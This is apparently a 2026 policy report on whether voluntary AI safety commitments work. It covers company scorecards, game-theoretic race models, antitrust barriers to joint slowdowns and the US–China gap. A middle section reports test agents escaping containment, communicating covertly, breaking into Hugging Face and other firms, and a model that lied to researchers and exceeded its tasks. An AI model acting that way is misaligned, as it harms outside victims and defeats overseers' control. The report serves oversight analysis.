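The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

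Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another. Palantir seems to account for the whole difference, because it scores zero in the text but full marks in the table. Companies did little better on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, at 34%. They did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92%, but half of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark.

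A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, and a company might protect its weights well without telling anyone how, since the details could help a thief. The scoring could also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was doing something else that undermined it. For example, Meta earned its point on protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

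The 53% is therefore the share of their promises that companies had publicly shown they were keeping, not a measure of how much those promises changed their behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet it and what they changed as a result. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't require such a report.

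### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

A newer scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies from the United States, China and Europe. A panel of outside experts uses 37 indicators to grade each company from A+ to F in six areas. The institute isn't a neutral judge of the industry, as it organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

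| Area | Number of indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

Anthropic ranked first overall in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

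These grades measure companies against what the panel thinks they should do, which is often more than they promised. The safety framework grades come closest to measuring whether companies kept their Seoul commitments, because companies there mainly promised to publish a framework. No company scored above a B- in that area. xAI and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but failed the index overall. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

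OpenAI had the highest score for the White House commitments, and the index ranked it first for risk assessment, partly because it tested its models for more dangers than before. The index came out in early July 2026, and within days OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own risk tests.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published six weeks after the attack, describes a series of missed warnings. In May, agents in training found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had not enabled either. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who later had to respond didn't understand what it meant.

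*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents during a test, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. A week later the agents caused an internal service to fail. OpenAI's security team fixed the problems it knew about, and testing resumed. Within days the agents found another way out, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

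Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly a day later.

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the version it was using by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

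The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI took no extra precautions as a result. The reporters saw the emails but seem to rely on the employees' word for that last claim.

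凤凰网's *OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesman said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but recognises that it needs to improve faster.

It is hard to say which promise OpenAI broke, because none of the eight White House commitments covers keeping a model contained while a company tests it. Under the first, companies agreed to test for dangerous cyber abilities, which is what OpenAI was doing. A company could therefore have kept all eight promises and still caused the breach.

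The fourth promise, to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, is easier to judge. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for it because the company had a reward programme that covered its AI systems. In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's head of security at first belittled the researchers' work, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September another group reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the official programme made no progress on the report until one of the researchers contacted friends at OpenAI. The company then fixed the flaw and paid $500. Two complaints don't prove that the whole programme works badly, but a score based on published documents would not reflect them.

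### The intrusions at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three cases since April in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. In the most harmful case, a model accessed several hundred rows of real data in a company's database.

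Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began. It notified the victims four days later and published its account on 30 July. It also temporarily halted AI training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, which it said had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, after further experiments led it to conclude that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to finish their task. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

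OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, was also flattering. It credited the company's own security team with discovering the unusual activity and didn't mention the warning signs of May and June (OpenAI, 2026). Both companies called their first findings preliminary, and both later published less flattering versions without a court order. But the first statements made the incidents seem less serious than they were. An outside auditor who relies on what a company says soon after an accident could likewise underestimate it.

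Meta disclosed much less. On 5 August it acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, but it didn't name the victim. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls this a "very brief and vague statement". *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's case. Meta said it was still investigating and promised a full account later (Fortune, 2026).

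凤凰网 reports that Google has disclosed similar incidents, in which its models left their test environment and attacked other computers without the company's knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, also reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

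Ranking the companies by how many incidents each has disclosed would be unfair, because a developer with none may be careful or may not have checked. A company that searches hundreds of millions of records will find more incidents than one that doesn't look. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions, which might have stayed unknown without its search. OpenAI has the most known cases, about a dozen by late September, and some experts consider them the most disturbing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs a research nonprofit, blames careless training and very poor security at OpenAI, but adds that its competitors aren't much better.

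### Disclosure and restraint without a legal duty

OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts, though no American law required them to. OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long. OpenAI also let two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine about 1,300 records of what its agents did, including the agents' reasoning, and the two groups published 91 pages of their own. METR called this "an excellent precedent".

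OpenAI asked the groups conducting that review to look only at 7 to 13 July. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) later revealed that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI's own report also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. In September, Anthropic went further, agreeing to let METR examine records beyond the dates of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, but Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it thinks necessary.

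Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence than OpenAI's that companies will report their own failures. Hugging Face had already made the attack on it public, so OpenAI probably couldn't have hidden its part for long. Anthropic could have stayed silent about break-ins that two of its victims hadn't noticed. It had some reason to speak, since a leak would have been far more embarrassing and disclosing the break-ins let it point out how they differed from OpenAI's. But a company that cared only about avoiding trouble might well have kept quiet.

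OpenAI also slowed its work, pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks and holding back certain larger training runs for longer. In the same period, it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework, which had committed it to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety.

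OpenAI's delay of its Astra model is the clearest recorded case of a company keeping a voluntary promise to its own disadvantage. OpenAI had to decide for itself whether the model had reached the level that triggered the pause, and it had an obvious commercial reason to decide that it hadn't. It also told the White House about the delay without being obliged to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had removed a similar promise from its own framework that February.

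But the restraint was fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Later that month it disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases nobody had noticed. It again paused training of its most advanced models.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had disobeyed instructions in testing, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

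OpenAI's own tests found a serious fault and the company gave up a launch planned for October, which is how defenders of self-regulation say the system should work. The decision is weaker evidence for their view because it came after two months of bad publicity and one day before the White House accord. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so shelving an update was a smaller sacrifice than holding back its main product would have been.

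### What regulated companies would have done

To judge whether voluntary promises worked better or worse than law, researchers would need to know how the same companies would have behaved under regulation. Wang and colleagues found little evidence on this in 2025 because voluntary promises and laws on AI were both so new.

Comparing countries doesn't help much in judging whether laws make AI companies safer. The Future of Life Institute points out that Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in its index although the European Union leads in regulating AI safety. This is weak evidence against regulation, because EU officials couldn't yet enforce the AI Act's duties on developers when the index came out, and the act also covers other companies in the index.

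Differences between American companies are more informative. Anthropic earned a C+ and xAI an F, though both face the same federal rules. When promises are voluntary, a company's safety seems to depend heavily on who runs it. A binding minimum might have changed a great deal at xAI but little at Anthropic. This fits Short and Toffel's finding about industrial plants with poor compliance records.

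The companies also faced legal pressure. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, two days before the company published its report, and other states had told it to preserve its documents. California's incident-reporting rule was already in force. Some of the companies' seemingly voluntary openness may have come from fear of lawsuits and new legislation. In that case, they might disclose less if Congress overrode state laws without replacing them.

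Existing laws might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach either. California's law mainly requires OpenAI to follow a safety framework the company wrote itself. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter to Meta in August that called for federal testing standards, rules on containing models during tests, and a duty to disclose incidents. A containment rule would fill the gap left by the White House commitments. But officials would have to keep it up to date, since OpenAI had tested its containment and the agents still got out through flaws nobody knew about.

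A duty to report near misses might have made more difference. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents on the internet without permission. If the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting any loss of control had been in force then, the government would have received a report by early June, more than a month before the attack. That assumes OpenAI's staff would have recognised the incident as a loss of control, which their managers failed to do in July. For the report to help, officials would also have had to take it more seriously than OpenAI's executives took their employees' warnings.

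## Whether voluntary restraint can last when companies compete

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back its Astra model for some weeks, to its own disadvantage. Holding back models year after year would be harder, because a careful company can lose customers to hastier ones. Economists and philosophers study this problem with simple games in which each company chooses how careful to be, and its result depends partly on the others' choices.

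### A game with two companies

Suppose two AI companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or hasty. If they make the same choice, they split the prize. If only one is hasty, it wins the whole prize. Each hasty company also adds 20 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, in which each company would lose 150, whoever caused it.

Two careful companies get 50 each. Two hasty ones also expect half the prize, but a 40% chance of losing 150 lowers each one's expected result by 60, to −10. If only one is hasty, it expects 100 minus 30, or 70, while the careful one wins nothing and expects to lose 30. The table gives the expected result for one company.

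| This company's choice | If the other is careful | If the other is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | −30 |
| Hasty | 70 | −10 |

Haste gives a company 20 more in both columns, so two companies that reason correctly end up with −10 each when they could have had 50 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither company is reckless or doubts the danger.

Any penalty above 20 reverses this. With a fine of 25 for haste, the hasty company's results fall to 45 and −35, so each company does better by being careful, whatever the other does. Both would then be careful, so neither would pay the fine, and each would be 60 better off than in the race. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law that restricts it. A voluntary promise could work as well as a fine, but only if breaking it lowered the company's result by more than 20 through lost customers, staff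 or reputation.

The dilemma depends on the numbers. Rushing gains a company an extra 50 but adds 30 to its expected losses from a disaster. If each company lost more than 250 in a disaster instead of 150, it would be better off being careful, even without a penalty for rushing. People who disagree about whether AI companies can restrain themselves may be disagreeing about how much a catastrophe would hurt the companies, or how likely the companies think it is.

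### A foreign company that no penalty reaches

The model can also include a foreign company that is always hasty and that domestic penalties can't reach. If one home company is careful, the other can be hasty and tie with the foreign company, for an expected payoff of −10. If it is careful too, it loses the whole prize to the foreign company, and its expected payoff is −30. The temptation to be hasty, which is the difference between these payoffs, is still 20.

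According to the race argument, a law that made both home companies careful would let their foreign competitor win. By the same reasoning, so would a voluntary promise that both companies kept. Foreign competition also tempts them to break the promise, which carries no fine to deter them. Anyone who thinks competition with China is too fierce for regulation should therefore also doubt that companies will hold back by choice.

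In this example, the home companies do worse if everyone races than if they are both careful and lose the prize abroad. If all three companies race, they split the prize three ways and face a 60% risk of disaster, so each expects about −57. If both home companies are careful, each expects −30. Racing together becomes the better choice for them only if the prize is worth more than 180. Politicians who say that whoever wins in AI wins overall are in effect claiming that the prize is very large.

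### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

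A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n among n equal teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

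s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

If two teams have full enmity and μ is 1, so that skill can matter as much as safety, each team chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, the risk falls to zero.

An American official who calls a Chinese victory a catastrophe is describing a level of enmity (e) close to 1, where the model predicts the most danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. But every team in their model has the same enmity towards every other, so the model doesn't cover American companies that would mind losing to China much more than losing to each other.

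They also found, to their surprise, that information about the teams' skill makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own skill or both teams' skill. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Each team chooses its safety level once, the first AI settles the contest, and nobody can punish a team that took risks. Real developers release one model after another and share the market, so a company that falls behind on one release can still take the lead with a later one.

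### Later models that disagree

Models also differ in who they assume suffers from a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on developers that skip safety steps, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that everyone suffers equally. A company then can't escape the disaster by holding back, so the potential harm doesn't affect its decision, and it acts on the fear of coming second. This conclusion is too strong if a company's own haste adds to the risk. In the two-company game, holding back lets a company avoid the expected loss of 30 from its own haste, though not the 30 from its rival's.

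*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race towards AGI, meaning AI with general abilities like a human's, is not a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. The table above treats the other company's choice as fixed. If one company's haste reliably provokes the other's, each company is choosing between 50, when both are careful, and −10, when both rush, so care is better.

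Whether companies can respond to each other is the main point on which two models from the autumn of 2026 differ. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on λ, which is roughly the rate of disaster the firms would face if both raced:

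- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent restraint can't last.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or restraint can last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last and all-out racing can't.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example with λ at 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing is about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader gains by slowing. For firms in that position, a good reason to trust each other matters more than a fine.

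Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about promises. He models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing the best human scientists. If they race, each puts half its computing power into making models more capable, and they get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one company adopted that rule, its rivals would slow down only a little and the risk would fall to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

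The 75% is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. The comparison between one company and all three is therefore more informative than the percentages. His ideal rule would also nearly halt research on more capable models, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. If the rule could delay the companies by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47%.

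Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, so each company would gain as much from hurrying as before. The accord's audits could still help. If they led every company to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would offset some of the added safety by racing faster.

In Gan's model, each company chooses one speed for the whole period, so no company can slow down to reward the others or speed up to punish them. This largely explains why a voluntary pledge fails in his model but can last in Fudenberg and Koh's.

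In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. The level of risk didn't have the predicted effect, which is a problem for any theory in which greater danger leads companies to hold back. Volunteers in a laboratory have much less at stake than the head of an AI company, but being behind is common in this industry.

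### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Companies acknowledge competitive pressure in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and determine that it wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

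There is a reasonable case for such a clause. Once one company sells a model that helps people write dangerous software, a second company prevents less harm by withholding the same ability. But if every developer promises only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, that developer sets the industry's standard. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet, in which each team lowers its precautions a little in response to the others.

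Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them adequately safe, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay mainly when it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. This condition fits the two-company game, since a company that is ahead can slow down without coming last.

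A few months later, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Anthropic said a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Felstead notes that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused.

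Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. He describes a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves well attracts better staff and its rivals copy it. Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In terms of the game, he is describing a penalty for haste, in which less careful companies lose recruits to more careful ones.

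He is judging his own company's strategy, but some evidence supports him. Anthropic came first in the AI Safety Index of July 2026, and even a critic like Karpf wrote in September that it was winning the commercial race. In the simple game a careful company would finish last, but Anthropic has not. Still, it earned only a C+ in the index, and five months earlier it had dropped its most demanding promise. Recruits can reward a company for practices they hear about, but a quietly shortened test is harder for them to notice. Mowshowitz adds that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so pushes its rivals to build powerful models faster as well as more carefully.

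### The slowdown calls of September 2026

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement calling on the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei's essay and his rivals' endorsements followed in September.

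If the game describes the industry well, the chief executives had good reason to endorse a slowdown. They would all prefer everyone to be careful, and they lose little by saying so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* likewise described a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance about the other. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. Altman did accept one setback, saying that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale.

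Amodei's plan called for companies to embed evaluators, which each could do alone, and to accept a common limit on the speed of development, which required rivals to cooperate. Anthropic's embedded evaluators had begun work by November. President Trump rejected the calls for a limit, and the accord let each company set its own speed. OpenAI paused some training that month and shelved a model, but because of faults in its own systems, not under any agreement. In November Amodei wrote that "now everything is happening faster" and was still asking for a limit, by then in the form of a law.

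Ten weeks is a short time for rivals to negotiate a common limit, so the lack of one doesn't prove that the executives were insincere. They may have been unwilling to slow down, or may have feared that agreeing to do so would break the law.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law, though a company that slows down alone does not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as deals to fix prices or limit output, whatever the companies' aims. Felstead warns that a joint pause could be condemned this way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

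Safety might not be an acceptable defense even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges might make an exception for AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiff's loss.

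The legal risk of a joint pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause. A formal contract between them would be much riskier, and an arrangement in which each company separately hires the same auditor would fall somewhere in between. The features that would keep companies to a pause, such as firm commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating, are also the best evidence in court that an illegal agreement exists.

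The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the executives had agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide.

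The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation. Their complaint, as Huamani quotes it, is about the "shortcut" of replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. They will have to show that the executives agreed to something and didn't merely voice the same opinion in public, which may be difficult. But even an unsuccessful suit could make the companies more nervous about talking to each other. The plaintiffs would still let each company hold back alone, but that choice scores −30 in the two-company game.

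Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government in his essay to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies at one stage of this year's talks on the annual defence bill.

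The administration was hostile to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that request safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later described the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to keep new competitors out. The charge would be fair if an agreement set standards that newcomers couldn't afford to meet. It fits a slowdown by the leading companies less well, since slowing down would help everyone behind them catch up.

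In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published unsigned answers from a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a special antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance, such as a Justice Department letter telling companies how it views a particular plan. One warned that companies have long used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they couldn't be relied on to keep AI safe.

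Guidance would help only partly, because it wouldn't bind state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases, or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at a defined level of danger, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. This is awkward for supporters of self-regulation, because companies need the government's help to safely arrange the kind of restraint most likely to work.

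### Repeated dealings, reputation and inspection

Companies that compete repeatedly can punish each other for breaking a promise. Suppose the two companies in the table play the same game every year, and each promises to be careful as long as the other is. A company that cheats in the first year earns 70 that year instead of 50. After that both companies race, and it earns −10 a year instead of 50, a loss of 60 each year against a single gain of 20. If there is always at least a one-in-four chance of another year, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain.

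Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result in their more detailed model. When the danger is in the middle range, two firms can hold each other to a safe pace by threatening to race permanently after any breach. The threat is believable because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. This requires no regulator, so it is a serious answer to the claim that competition always destroys voluntary restraint.

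Voluntary restraint lasts only if companies can see what their rivals are doing. If a company could cheat for three years before anyone noticed, it would gain 60 before rivals began to punish it. AI developers use new models internally before releasing them, which gives a cheat time to build a lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the same middle range, restraint survives only if the delay before rivals notice is short enough. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could shorten that delay.

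Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can use information about their rivals to catch cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose only once, so they can use it only to decide how much safety to give up. Evaluators might get most of the benefit with less of the danger by reporting whether a company has kept its promise, without revealing how advanced its models are.

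Reputation can also discourage cheating, as the race to the top is meant to do. But all these methods depend on being able to punish a cheater later. If a company believed its next model would improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up, the threat of later punishment would not deter it. Voluntary restraint may therefore be weakest when the technology is most dangerous.

A foreign rival outside the arrangement makes cooperation harder but still possible. If the hasty foreign company competes every year, two careful home companies expect −30 each. A company that broke its promise would still gain 20 in the first year, but it would then lose only about 27 a year in the race that followed, compared with 60 without the foreign rival. The promise would hold if the chance of another year were at least 43%, up from 25%. But if the prize were worth more than 180, the home companies would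 do better racing than holding back together, so the threat of a race would no longer deter either from breaking its promise.

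## Whether regulation would cost the United States its lead over China

Whether a safety law could erase the American lead depends mainly on how long the lead is and how much delay the law would cause. Researchers have measured the lead several times, but nobody has directly measured the delay from a frontier AI law. Simple arithmetic and studies of other regulations give some idea of it.

### How far behind Chinese models are

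Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI calculates that the gap averaged seven months between 2023 and December 2025, ranging from four to 14. It combines each model's results on many tests into one score and compares when the two countries' models reached the same level.

The federal testing centre, then called CAISI (2026), used a similar method in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model it tested in April. The method comes from school exams, where examiners want to compare students who answered questions of different difficulty. The chance that a model solves a task is

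p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. The centre found the values of θ and δ that best fitted its results, giving equal weight to five subjects, including cybersecurity and mathematics. DeepSeek's model came out about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older.

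DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of only two months. The centre chose its tests before it saw any results, and two of the nine weren't fully public, so developers couldn't easily train a model to pass them. The centre is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

Headlines about the gap often use percentages, which make it look much smaller. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the performance difference at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. A percentage depends heavily on the choice of test. In the federal centre's results, DeepSeek's model scored 90% on a set of hard science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 32% on a set of cybersecurity problems, against 71%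 for GPT-5.5.

The gap between Chinese and US models seemed to shrink in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) placed the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier on Epoch AI's scale. The gap was only 1.2 to 1.6 months on a different index, which gives more weight to everyday office and coding tasks.

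These figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Kimi K3 is now. scaling01 also estimated when a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos, with central estimates of about 8.6 to 11 months after Mythos appeared in April. This gap is longer because Mythos was far ahead of the models that Kimi K3 had caught up with.

American companies were also holding back some of their best models that summer, which made the visible gap smaller than the real one. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu, said the gap "may in fact be widening" for this reason.

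Kimi K3 was further behind on the abilities that worry security officials most. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

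By late November, forecasts for Chinese AI had worsened. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

### A 45-day review and a 10% slowdown

Suppose the lead is six months, and Chinese developers keep advancing at the pace American developers would have kept without any new rule. A law like Senator Warner's bill, which would give officials access to each model 45 days before release, would delay each release by at most a month and a half. The delay could be shorter, because companies already spend some weeks testing a finished model and officials could work at the same time.

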